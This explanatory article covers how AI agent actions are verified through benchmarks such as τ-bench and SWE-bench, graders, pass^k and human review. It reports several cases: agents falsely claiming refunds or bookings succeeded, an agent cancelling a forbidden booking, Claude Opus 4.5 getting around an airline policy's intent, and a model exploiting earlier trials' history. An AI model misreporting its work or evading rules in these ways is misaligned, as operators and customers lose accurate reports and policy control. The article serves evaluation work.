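# Automated verification of AI agent actions through testing, tracing and telemetry

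## What it means to verify an agent's action

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software that runs it, and it pursues a task over many steps by calling outside programs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, distinguishes agents from chatbots by the loop in which an agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until the task is done. Companies now let agents change bookings, edit code, issue refunds and renew prescriptions. These actions all alter something outside the conversation, and some are hard to undo.

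It is impractical for a person to check every action of an agent that takes thousands a day, so engineers hand most of the checking to programs and try to save human attention for the cases that need it. They run tests before release, write rules that block certain actions, record what the agent does, take measurements from the system in use, and release it in small steps. How well this works depends on what is being checked, because "the action was correct" can mean several things, and an action can be correct in one sense but not in another.

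### One refund, from message to database row

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) built *τ-bench* at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. It simulates an online shop in which one language model plays the customer and another plays the agent. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop permits only one return or exchange per order. If she has to choose, she wants the option that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save.

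The agent starts by finding Mei Davis's customer record, using either her email address or her name and postcode. It then looks up the order, which lists the bottle as a blue one-litre steel model at $54.04. Both steps are tool calls (requests to an outside program) that only read data. The return would save her $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, so the agent should propose the return, list the details and wait for a clear yes before calling `return_delivered_order_items`, which changes the order. This tool takes three arguments, which are the order number, the bottle's item number and the credit card to refund. The order's status then becomes "return requested", and Davis gets an email about how to send the bottle back.

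The trace of this run, sometimes called a "transcript" or "trajectory", is the ordered record of every message, every tool call with its arguments, and every result. The outcome is the state of the database afterwards. The grader is whatever determines whether the run passed, in this case a short piece of code that compares the final database with the one Yao and colleagues worked out in advance and searches the agent's messages for "54.04" and "41.64".

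If the agent ends with "refund issued", that message alone doesn't prove the refund happened, since a language model can write it whether or not the tool call went through. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, makes the same distinction with a flight booking. The agent may report that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In Mei Davis's case, "refund issued" would be wrong even after an otherwise flawless run, because the row reads "return requested" and the bottle is still at her house.

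False reports of this kind are common among failures. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 recorded runs from τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, of which 1,730 had failed. In the airline and retail tasks, just under half of the failures ended with a claim of success, or about 6% of all runs, including successful ones. In Advani's example, an agent announces a $686 refund that the database has no record of. In the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also inspect the state, only 3% of failures ended with a claim of success. This suggests that independent checking helps, although Advani had just 15 such cases and declines to claim that it caused the difference.

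*RUIBench* (2026), a test of coding agents that control robots, reports that 82.1% of failed episodes with Anthropic's Claude Code, and 70.9% with OpenAI's Codex, ended in a claim of completion. The agents usually already had evidence of the failure. A second model that saw only the last images the agent had received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's. Agents made most of the claims without taking a fresh look at the scene. A false report can also spread to other applications. In one case from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), an agent announced a flight booking that it had never confirmed, then entered the flights in a real Google Calendar with a reservation number.

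### Effect, permission, intent and accountability

A grader can check whether the return exists by reading the row, but the shop cares about more than that. It helps to separate four questions: whether the action had the intended effect, whether it was permitted, whether the customer wanted it, and who is responsible for it.

A program can verify an action's effect best, provided that it can read the state and somebody has specified what the state should be. Yao and colleagues worded each customer's instructions so that only one final database state could be correct, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to find ambiguities. A real shop has no specified final state for a new customer message. A program can still check that a claimed return has a matching database row, which would expose a missing return but not the return of the wrong item. Checking each call separately is also not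 enough. When the software in *RUIBench* reported failed single actions back to the agent, the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Automatic retries lowered it to 75.0% but did not increase task success.

Whether an action is permitted depends on the shop's rules. Some are enforced in code. For example, the exchange tool returns an error if the order has not arrived or if the payment method is missing from the customer's profile. Others exist only as text that the agent should follow, including the rule that the customer must say yes first. An agent that returned the bottle without asking would still leave the database in the correct state, which is why Yao and colleagues concede that a matching database may be necessary but not sufficient.

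In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) of Amadeus, a travel-technology company, ran three models on τ-bench and had GPT-5 check the traces for six kinds of breach. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that had passed contained at least one breach, depending on the model and the task domain. These figures count minor and serious breaches equally, so a run that misquotes a baggage rule counts the same as one that makes a forbidden cancellation.

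The text of a call does not always reveal whether it will do harm. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) gives the example of a coding agent that proposes `make clean && make`, an ordinary command to delete old build files and recompile. The command is harmless in one workspace but does damage in another, because the tools in the workspace determine what it does. Checks based only on the text blocked both the dangerous commands and their harmless counterparts.

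Checking an action against what the customer wanted is harder still. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, the user agreed to $69 and the agent charged $209, which a program could catch by comparing the two numbers. It could also check that the user said yes before the call. But Mei Davis expressed her wish to save as much as possible only in a sentence, so a program has to rely on somebody's interpretation of it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) separates what a task authorises from what the person wants. Paying for an airport ride that the user requested is within the task, though the user may still prefer to be asked first. Phoning the airport to confirm the flight was outside the task in Yan's experiment, yet 30 of the 34 participants who approved every action by hand allowed it.

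If an agent sends a refund to the wrong person, some company or employee has to explain the error and bear the loss. Law and contracts determine who that is, and a trace of the agent's run can only provide evidence.

### What each method can see, and when

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tasks like Mei Davis's, each with success criteria. Developers run it before release and again after each change to the agent. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures. Unlike live traffic, the suite comes with answers to check against, but it covers only situations that somebody thought to include.

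A policy check comes later, after the agent decides on a tool call but before the tool runs. It compares the proposed call with a stated rule, such as a $100 limit on refunds, and allows the call, blocks it or escalates it to a person. This can stop a particular bad refund before any money moves. The check can use only what can be known before the call runs, which for `make clean` may not be much.

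The trace grows while the agent works and remains afterwards. Telemetry is the continuous stream of traces and measurements from a system in use, such as the number of refunds per hour. Both can reveal things that checking only the final state misses. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes two runs in which the same delivery of audio clips failed at first. One agent apologised, and the other claimed to have delivered the clips. Both later succeeded by another route, and a grader that read only the final state gave them the same full reward. Similarly, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the commands an agent runs while writing code may have effects that never appear in the code. Live monitoring also has drawbacks. Anthropic's guide lists noisy signals, the lack of an answer key to grade against, and problems that reach users before anyone notices them.

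A staged rollout takes weeks or months. A shop might start by having a clerk approve each of the agent's refunds, then allow small refunds without approval, and raise the limit only if the previous stage went well.

Evaluators disagree about how much of the trace a grader should judge. Anthropic advises developers to grade what the agent produced and not the path it took, because agents regularly find valid routes that nobody foresaw and a test of exact steps would fail them. This seems right for checking an action's effect, but checking whether the action was permitted requires examining the path, since a refund without an identity check breaks the rules whatever the final state of the database. The sample refund task in Anthropic's guide checks that the ticket is resolved and the refund processed, and it also requires calls that verify the customer's identity, pay out at most $100 and send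 a confirmation.

### Code, models and people as graders

The same sample task adds a model grader, meaning a language model that scores the run against written criteria. Its criteria ask whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. The guide compares three kinds of grader, and applied to a refund the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Grader | Cost and speed | Typical error | Suitable question about a refund |
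|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Cheap and fast, with reproducible results | Rejects a valid result that does not fit the expected pattern | Does the row exist, with the right item and card? |
| Model | Dearer than code; the verdict can vary between runs | Accepts work that looks complete | Did the agent explain the options clearly? |
| Person | Expensive and slow | Tires, or disagrees with other raters | Does this customer deserve an exception? |

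Code-based graders can make large errors. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher at the company then found, among other faults, that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…". With the bugs fixed and a less restrictive set-up around the model, the score rose to 95%. The same model was marked as failing a τ²-bench booking task because it found a loophole in the policy that served the customer better. Anthropic was evaluating its own model in both cases, and a developer has more reason to look for grading faults when a score is low than when it is high.

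Model graders tend to err in the other direction, accepting work that failed. Microsoft (2026) warns that a grading model may give broken code a high score when the criteria leave gaps it lacks the knowledge to fill. It says a person almost always has to write the criteria for proprietary technology. Advani asked five models whether recorded customer-service runs had succeeded, and measured the answers by AUROC, the probability that a grader rates a random false success as more suspect than a random real one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and no model got above 0.65, even with the full task description. The confident wording of the agents' closing messages misled them. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83.

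Cao and colleagues reviewed 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged and found that 94% to 95% of the flags were correct, which seems to contradict Advani's results. The two seem compatible only because they measure different things, since checking flagged runs doesn't show how many breaches the grader missed. GPT-5 also had the policy and the correct answer in front of it, and had to identify the turn where something went wrong. Advani's graders, which included GPT-4o and o3-mini, are now old. Newer ones may do better, but a developer would have to measure that on the task at hand.

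### The arithmetic of human review

Any automatic check has two error rates. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable actions that it blocks or flags. The miss rate is the share of unacceptable actions that it lets through.

Take an agent that makes 10,000 tool calls a day, 10 of them harmful, and a person who needs 20 seconds to check one call. Checking them all takes 200,000 seconds, or about 56 hours, which is a day's work for seven people. Now put a filter in front, with a false-positive rate of 1% and a miss rate of 10%. It flags 9 of the 10 harmful calls and about 100 of the 9,990 harmless ones. The person receives about 109 flags and needs 36 minutes. One harmful call a day gets through. The share of flags that are real is

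9 / (9 + 99.9) ≈ 8%.

Most of the flags are false because harmless calls outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, and catching more of the harmful calls hardly changes that. A filter that caught all ten would raise the share of flags that are real to 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47% and shorten the review to about six minutes. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) makes the same argument about computer intrusion alarms. With 20 suspicious records among a million a day, even a detector that caught every one would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson expected a security officer who kept getting false alarms to learn to ignore all alarms.

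The calculation requires knowing how common harm is. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that test collections are a poor guide because they contain far more harm than real use does. Advani's word-frequency classifier shows the effect of this difference. When set to flag 10% of runs, it found 72% of the false successes, and half its flags were correct. But about 7% of those runs were false successes. If only 1 in 1,000 were, the same error rates would leave little more than 1% of the flags correct. The benchmark paper favors starting from the reviewers' capacity and deriving the tolerable false-positive rate from it. Ten minutes of review a day allows 30 flags, which in the example means a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. A stricter threshold usually lets more harm through.

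The calculation also assumes that a person can judge each call on its own and that all harmful calls are equally bad. The figure of 20 seconds per call is a guess. Participants in Yan's study who reviewed all 18 actions by hand spent about 8 seconds on each, and at that speed full review would take 22 hours. They approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the task, but this is not purely an error rate, because some of those approvals surely reflect what the participants wanted.

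Most importantly, the calculation assumes that the reviewer makes no errors. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), paid testers caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, a reviewer who spent 56 hours checking every call would stop one or two of the ten harmful ones. Reviewers may do better when they check only flagged calls, of which one in twelve is harmful, than when they check every call, of which one in a thousand is, but the calculation can't show whether they do.

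---

*Correction to the paragraph on Cao and colleagues' 131 airline runs: the sentence beginning "The results are compatible" contains a stray drafting remark. It should read: "The results are compatible, because a check of flagged runs gives no idea of how many breaches the grader overlooked."*

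## Customer-service agents tested against the final state of a database

When a program does the grading, people still have to write the tasks and the correct answers, and fix any answers that turn out to be wrong. Several outside teams have audited τ-bench, the suite that includes the example of Mei Davis's water bottle, so what that work involved is known fairly precisely.

Yao and colleagues released τ-bench in June 2024 with 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They designed the database tables and tools by hand, used a language model to help fill the tables, then wrote and checked the customers' scenarios by hand. Sierra has extended the suite twice. τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools, so the agent must guide the customer through part of the repair. τ³-Bench (2026) added banking and phone calls, and corrected the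 older tasks.

### One airline task

The airline tasks work like the shop tasks. The agent has a written policy and tools that read or change the database, and the model playing the customer has private instructions about what to ask for. The grader's reference solution lists the correct tool calls and any figures that the agent must tell the customer.

In one task, a customer wants to upgrade reservation FQ8APE from basic economy to economy, make Omar Rossi the passenger, add three checked bags and pay with a gift card. The agent looks up the customer, finds the right reservation among several, and confirms the changes and the payment method. It then makes three calls that change the database. One sets the cabin to economy on both flights and charges the gift card, one replaces the passenger, and one adds three free bags.

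When the conversation ends, the grader takes a fresh copy of the database and runs the reference tool calls on it. It then computes a hash of each database, a short code that differs if any entry differs, and compares the two. It also searches the agent's messages for the required figures, although this task has none. Each check yields 0 or 1, and the score is their product:

reward = (databases match) × (all required figures appear)

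These details come from *τ²-Bench: Airline* (2026) by OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many model providers. OpenRouter describes a run in which GPT-5.1 completed this task and scored 1. In another task, GPT-4o-mini correctly downgraded five bookings but told the customer that this saved $14,965 instead of $23,553, and scored 0. An agent that gave the exact amount, $23,552.50, would also score 0, because the grader searches for "23553".

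Only calls that change the database can affect the hash. *SABER*, a study from Amazon (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025), found that such calls make up 14% to 18% of an agent's steps. Each extra or missing one cut the odds of success by 55% to 96%, depending on the model and domain, whereas an extra or missing read cut them by at most 19%. This difference arises partly because the grader ignores reads, but it is still a reason for developers to check the database-changing calls first in the trace of a failed run.

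### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in another. OpenRouter gives the example of a customer who wants to cancel reservation EHGLP3, a basic economy booking more than 24 hours old and without insurance. The policy forbids cancelling such a booking. GPT-4o-mini refused in one run, but in another it cancelled the booking and promised a $208 refund.

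Evaluators use two measures for repeated runs. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Suppose that each trial succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k trials then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds in every other case, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For all k to succeed, the probabilities multiply:

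pass^k = p^k.

With a success rate of 75%, the two measures soon diverge:

| Trials | pass@k | pass^k |
|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 75% | 75% |
| k = 3 | 1 − 0.25³ ≈ 98.4% | 0.75³ ≈ 42.2% |
| k = 10 | 1 − 0.25¹⁰ ≈ 99.9999% | 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 5.6% |

pass@k suits a programmer who can generate ten solutions, test them all and keep one that works. An airline can't do this with its customers. The run that cancelled EHGLP3 would have cancelled a real booking, and it is no comfort to that customer that another run got it right. pass@2 would nevertheless count those two runs as a success. If ten customers make the same request, pass^10 is the probability that the agent serves all of them correctly.

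Trials are often not independent. Anthropic warns that runs on the same machine can all fail because the machine is short of memory, and reports that Claude gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left by earlier trials. When trials tend to succeed or fail together, pass^k is higher than the formula gives and pass@k is lower. If all ten runs always end the same way, both are 75%.

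Averaging over tasks has a similar effect even if the trials on each task are independent. If an agent always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest, both measures stay at 75% however large k is. A developer should therefore estimate pass^k for each task first and then average the estimates. If c of a task's n runs succeeded, the estimate is the share of groups of k runs that contain only successes, C(c, k) / C(n, k). With six successes in eight runs and k = 3, that is 20/56, or about 36%. Cubing the observed 75% gives 42%, and this method overestimates on average.

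Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model solved 65.3% of the tasks in WebArena, a test of web-browsing agents, on the first attempt and 72.4% within four attempts. If all the tasks had been equally hard and the attempts independent, the second figure would have been 98.5%, so most of the failures must have come from the same tasks each time.

An operator who wants to save human work can deal more easily with failures that are concentrated in a few kinds of request, because the operator can send those requests to people and leave the rest to the agent. If the failures are scattered, any request might fail. An agent with a 75% success rate fails 250 of 1,000 requests in both cases, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish them. On Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)* leaderboard, two agents with accuracies of 80.8% and 78.5% scored 0.65 and 0.50 for outcome consistency.

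### Wrong answers in the answer key

Cuadron and colleagues reviewed every airline and retail task by hand and found many errors in the reference solutions. In one task, the reference solution sent the customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight. The policy allows this only after the customer changes or cancels the booking, which this customer did not want to do, so an agent that followed the policy failed. The researchers estimate that such errors capped scores at about 70% on the airline tasks and 92% on the retail tasks.

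They also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions lacked necessary detail. One customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the grader accepts only one of them. Yao and colleagues put the retail tasks through repeated trial runs, which may be why the retail answers were more reliable.

The errors also changed which model scored higher. On the original airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.3% and GPT-5 scored 45.3%. On Amazon's corrected version, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 72.1% and GPT-5 scored 78.9%.

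At least one of the corrections is open to dispute. Cuadron and colleagues list the FQ8APE task as faulty because its answer key accepted only one order of the three changes. But a comparison of final databases shouldn't depend on the order unless the database records it. In OpenRouter's account of the successful GPT-5.1 run, the passenger change came first, whereas the original key started with the cabin upgrade, though OpenRouter may have used a corrected version.

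Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty. Princeton dropped these tasks, while Amazon rewrote the faulty ones it found. Dropping tasks takes less work, but it leaves only 26, so each accounts for almost four percentage points of the score. Both approaches required a person to check the answers against the policy, and rewriting an ambiguous instruction also required deciding what the imaginary customer wanted.

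According to Princeton HAL's *TAU-bench Airline*, Princeton withdrew one agent's results in December 2025 because the examples in the agent's instructions included tasks from the test. The grader could not detect this because the final databases were correct.

### An agent that does nothing

Some tasks ask for something the policy forbids, like cancelling EHGLP3, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, point out that an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. On the airline tasks, the empty agent beat an agent based on GPT-4o, which had scored 35%. An agent could pass another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks by printing the whole database, because the grader only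 checked whether certain text appeared in the answer.

The refusal tasks still have some value because weak agents often make the forbidden change when the simulated customer asks for it, as GPT-4o-mini did in one of its runs. In OpenRouter's results from October 2026, GPT-4.1 Nano scored 10.9% on the whole airline suite, far below what an empty agent would have scored on the original tasks. But a refusal task can't distinguish an agent that looked up the booking and explained the rule from one that refuses everything.

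An agent that does nothing is easy to run on every new version of the suite, and publishing its score next to the others would show readers how much of a result comes from inaction. Improving the tasks is harder, because the task writer has to decide what a good refusal includes, such as looking up the reservation and giving the right reason, and add a check for it. OpenRouter notes that each task already contains a sentence like "agent should refuse the cancellation", but that no grader uses it.

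Zhu and colleagues recommend that a reference solution cover every final state a successful agent could reach. They also recommend including parts of the database that the agent should leave alone, so that the comparison reveals unwanted changes. An agent that books the right flight but also deletes another customer's reservation would then fail.

### The route that nobody foresaw

Claude Opus 4.5 lost points for getting around a policy that forbids changes to basic economy flights. The graders expected the agent to refuse such changes, but according to Anthropic's system card, the model found two ways to make them. In some runs it cancelled the booking and made a new one for the desired date. In others it upgraded the ticket to economy, since the policy lets passengers change cabin, and then changed the flight, which is allowed in economy. The model's reasoning included the words "This is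 heartbreaking" when one simulated customer had to travel at another time because of a death in the family.

Whether these runs should have failed depends on what the airline wanted. The upgrade costs the customer money and follows the policy as written. Amazon also accepts an upgrade before a flight change in its corrected answers to at least one task. But Anthropic concedes that the model's behaviour conflicted with the apparent intent of the policy. An airline that sells cheap tickets on the condition that they can't be changed might not want its agent to explain how to change them.

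A person had to read the traces to discover why the runs had failed, but deciding whether they should have failed takes somebody with authority over the policy. Anthropic found that the behaviour stopped when the policy explicitly ruled out every way of making a change. A real airline could word its policy the same way, or block the sequence of calls while the agent runs.

Anthropic also corrected the loopholes and other faults in the airline tasks and sent the fixes to the benchmark's creators. Opus 4.5 scored 70.1% on the original version and 87.8% on the corrected one. The older Sonnet 4.5's score rose less, from 70.0% to 77.4%. Both original scores are almost exactly at the ceiling that Cuadron and colleagues estimated, which would explain why the two models scored nearly the same on the original tasks. Anthropic advised against using the original airline section to compare models or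 measure how well they follow policies.

Sierra included corrections from Amazon and Anthropic in τ³-bench, 21 months after the first release. Future AGI, a company that sells evaluation software, reports more than 75 task fixes. It also notes that the 2024 version is still online, with a warning that its tasks are out of date.

### What happens to solved tasks

Once an agent passes a task reliably, the task can no longer measure improvement, but it can still reveal when the agent gets worse. Anthropic describes such tasks as "graduating" to a regression suite, a set of tasks that the agent should pass nearly every time and that developers rerun after each change. According to its guide, companies with these suites can move to a new model in days, while those without them face weeks of testing. Anthropic gives no data for this claim, and it sells models, so it benefits when customers upgrade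 quickly.

Running 50 airline tasks ten times each produces 500 conversations. At the averages OpenRouter reports for Claude Fable 5, $0.92 and 2.1 minutes per task, this would cost about $460 and take about 17.5 hours, or much less if run in parallel. A tester who played the customer and checked the database by hand might need ten minutes per conversation, or about 83 hours in total. If the agent passes 98% of the automated runs, a person only has to read the traces of the ten failures.

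A task in a regression suite can fail even when nothing has broken. If each of 50 tasks passes 99% of the time, all 50 will pass in about 61% of runs (0.99^50). A developer who investigated every failed task would have a false alarm in about two of every five runs. Repeating the failed task several times before anyone reads the trace takes little effort and removes most of these false alarms.

OpenRouter similarly uses the airline tasks to monitor the companies that run the models, since the same model can perform differently depending on who serves it. GLM 5.3 Flash, for example, scored 75.6% with OpenRouter's default routing and 70.0% when served by DigitalOcean. OpenRouter uses such differences, among other signals, to steer requests to better providers. According to its own measurements, tool-call errors fell from 3.9% to 1.7% for the models concerned.

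### Scores in 2026

The suite's difficulty for current models depends on the domain. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists the best telecom score as 99.3%, by Claude Opus 4.6, so those tasks are now useful mainly as a regression suite. In the much harder banking domain, the agent has to search 698 internal documents, some of which mention tools that appear nowhere else, and then make the correct changes to the database. When Sierra released the banking tasks, the best model passed about 25% of them, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now lists Qwen3.8 Max first, with 51.3%.

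The airline results are harder to interpret because the scores seem to be limited more by the test than by the agents. In the run of 6 November 2026 listed in OpenRouter's *Benchmarks*, the best of 142 models scored 80.0%. OpenRouter concludes that models still have room to improve, since the leading ones fail one task in five. But in its October results, the top ten models, which included both Claude Fable 5 and Amazon's small Nova Micro, all scored between 78.0% and 79.9%, a smaller spread than the usual variation between runs of a single model. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.0%, well below the older GPT-5.1 at 77.1%. Someone would have to read the failed traces to determine how many of the remaining failures are the agents' fault.

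Even an accurate score of 80% may overstate how well an agent carries out changes. If 38% of the tasks still required only a refusal, an agent that passed all of those could score 80% while completing 68% of the tasks that require action. The corrected versions may contain a different share of refusal tasks.

Scores from different sources are also hard to compare. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 77.0% in OpenRouter's tests, between the two figures Anthropic reported. OpenRouter had Gemini 2.5 Flash play the customer, while Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.1 for that role and added advice about known mistakes to the agent's instructions.

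### Simulated and real customers

The choice of simulator matters because the simulated customer makes mistakes too. OpenRouter has seen it end the conversation before the agent was finished, reveal its private instructions, and keep a stuck agent going until the run reached the 200-step limit. Any of these mistakes can make a competent agent fail a run or a weak one pass. Barres, Dong and colleagues reduced the problem in the telecom tasks by restricting the customer's behaviour to what its tools and the state of its device allow.

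Even a simulator that made no mistakes could behave unlike a real customer. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) classifies τ-bench and τ²-bench as lacking emotional user behaviour. A scenario may involve a death in the family, but the simulated customer won't shout, lose patience or change the subject because of it.

Sierra's tests with phone calls suggest how much such differences can matter. With clean audio and no interruptions, voice agents passed 31% to 51% of the tasks. When Sierra added accents, background noise, poor connections and customers who interrupt, the range fell to 26%–38%. The agents often misheard a name or an email address, could not identify the customer and never recovered. These customers were still simulated. Barres wrote in May 2026 that voice agents had since closed most of the gap to text models that answer without extended reasoning.

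Simulated customers may also be too careful. Cuadron and colleagues had the agent ask the customer to confirm each change to the database, which raised one Qwen model's score on the corrected airline tasks from 58.0% to 68.7%. But the customer was a language model that could refer to its instructions. The participants in Yan's experiment approved many actions that went beyond the task, and a real airline passenger in a hurry might confirm a wrong date. Cuadron and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback varies more than simulated users' feedback.

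The simulation is therefore better at exposing certain faults than at predicting a success rate. If an agent cancels a booking against the policy when a polite simulated customer asks, there is little reason to expect it to refuse an angry real one. Passing is much weaker evidence of how often the agent will succeed with real passengers. An airline could turn a sample of its own resolved requests into simulated tasks and check whether the agent fails on the same kinds of request in simulation as in real use. Its staff would have to work out the correct final state for each task.

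## Coding agents: passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers

The task writers designed each airline task to have one correct final state, so the grader could compare the final database with a reference. But a bug usually has many correct fixes, and two of them may have no lines of code in common. Graders of coding agents therefore run the repaired program and check how it behaves.

### How SWE-bench Verified grades a patch

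SWE-bench takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on a reported problem, called an issue, and the pull request that fixed it. A pull request is a proposed change that the project's maintainers can merge into the main code. The agent receives the issue text and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write a patch (a set of edits to the code) without seeing the tests.

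OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes two groups of tests, and the agent's patch must pass every test in both to count as correct. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests come from the original pull request and check whether the agent solved the issue, since they fail on the old code and pass after the human fix. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass both before and after the human fix, so they check whether the agent broke something else.

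In one task, the function `kernS` in the algebra library SymPy crashes on the formula `(2*x)/(x-1)`. The new test calls the function with this formula and checks the result. An agent could make `kernS` return the right answer for this one input and leave the bug for similar formulas. The new test would pass, and so would the old ones, because nothing else had changed. Hiding the test wouldn't prevent this, since the issue contains the same formula.

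A patch can work and still be unfit to merge. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. The task was to send all of a program's warnings through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of each long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. Users see the same text either way, but if a maintainer later changes where `LOG_WARNING()` writes, the warnings will be split between two places.

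OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task subset of SWE-bench, in August 2024 after 93 software developers screened 1,699 tasks from the original suite. The developers flagged 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution and 38.3% for vague descriptions. They rated every task on these two points, but could report easily cheated tests only in a free-text comment. The screening was therefore better suited to finding tests that reject good patches than tests that accept bad ones.

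### METR's comparisons with human review

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has twice checked whether patches that pass such tests are fit to merge. METR's *Research Update* (2025) used 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib-js and three from hypothesis, a Python testing tool. The projects' developers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which couldn't see the tests, passed them in 38% of its runs (±19 percentage points). METR then reviewed one patch for each of 15 tasks. Four of these had passed the tests, and none was ready to merge.

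| Problem | 4 patches that passed | 11 patches that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 25% | 100% |
| Too few tests of its own | 100% | 91% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 75% | 89% |
| Formatting or type errors | 75% | 73% |
| Other problems of code quality | 50% | 64% |

Apart from the core function, the patches that passed had much the same problems as those that failed, although four patches are too few for a reliable comparison. Both projects are also large and have stricter standards than most. The reviewers worked for METR, so they were guessing what the maintainers would accept.

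METR (2026) published a larger study in March with four maintainers, two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and METR didn't tell them which patches came from an AI. The AI patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The main analysis counted a patch as accepted only if it passed the automated grader and a maintainer would have merged it.

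As a control, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On average, the maintainers' scores were 34.9 percentage points below the automated ones before this adjustment and 24.2 points below after it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the automated tests.

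The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject agents' patches at the same rate as human ones. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which were already part of their projects. If so, 68% is too high and the true gap is smaller. But METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents, since all four passing patches in the 2025 study were missing tests.

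The maintainers rejected patches mainly because they didn't fix the issue correctly, broke other code, or had poor code quality, such as being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions. The first two are faults in behaviour that the tests missed, so the maintainers weren't rejecting patches on taste alone. The mix of reasons varied by model. Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, and GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models.

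The models in these studies are now old. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 from September 2025, and Anthropic has since released Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5. The studies are good evidence that passing the tests and being accepted by maintainers are different standards, but the share of passing patches that maintainers would reject may be quite different today.

Maintainers make mistakes too, and a careful measurement is a better check on a claim about speed than their approval. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 changes that coding agents had proposed to make open-source software faster. They re-ran 30 that maintainers had merged. Eighteen delivered the promised improvement, three improved speed by less than claimed, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behaviour on inputs that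 no test covered. In the wider collection, maintainers merged one claimed 85-fold speed-up after 1.1 hours, and nobody reported measuring it again. Acceptance depended strongly on the agent's record in the project and was no higher for changes that came with tests.

### Faulty tests and remembered answers

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines whether the remaining failures were due to the models. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Because OpenAI picked tasks that models failed, that rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, but the 82 tasks alone make up 16% of its 500. The research group Epoch AI had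 earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the agent could not know. For example, the tests for a task from the Python tool pylint import a function named `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 18.8%, the tests cover features that the task description doesn't mention. One SymPy pull request fixed three separate issues, and its tests check all three, but the task describes only one.

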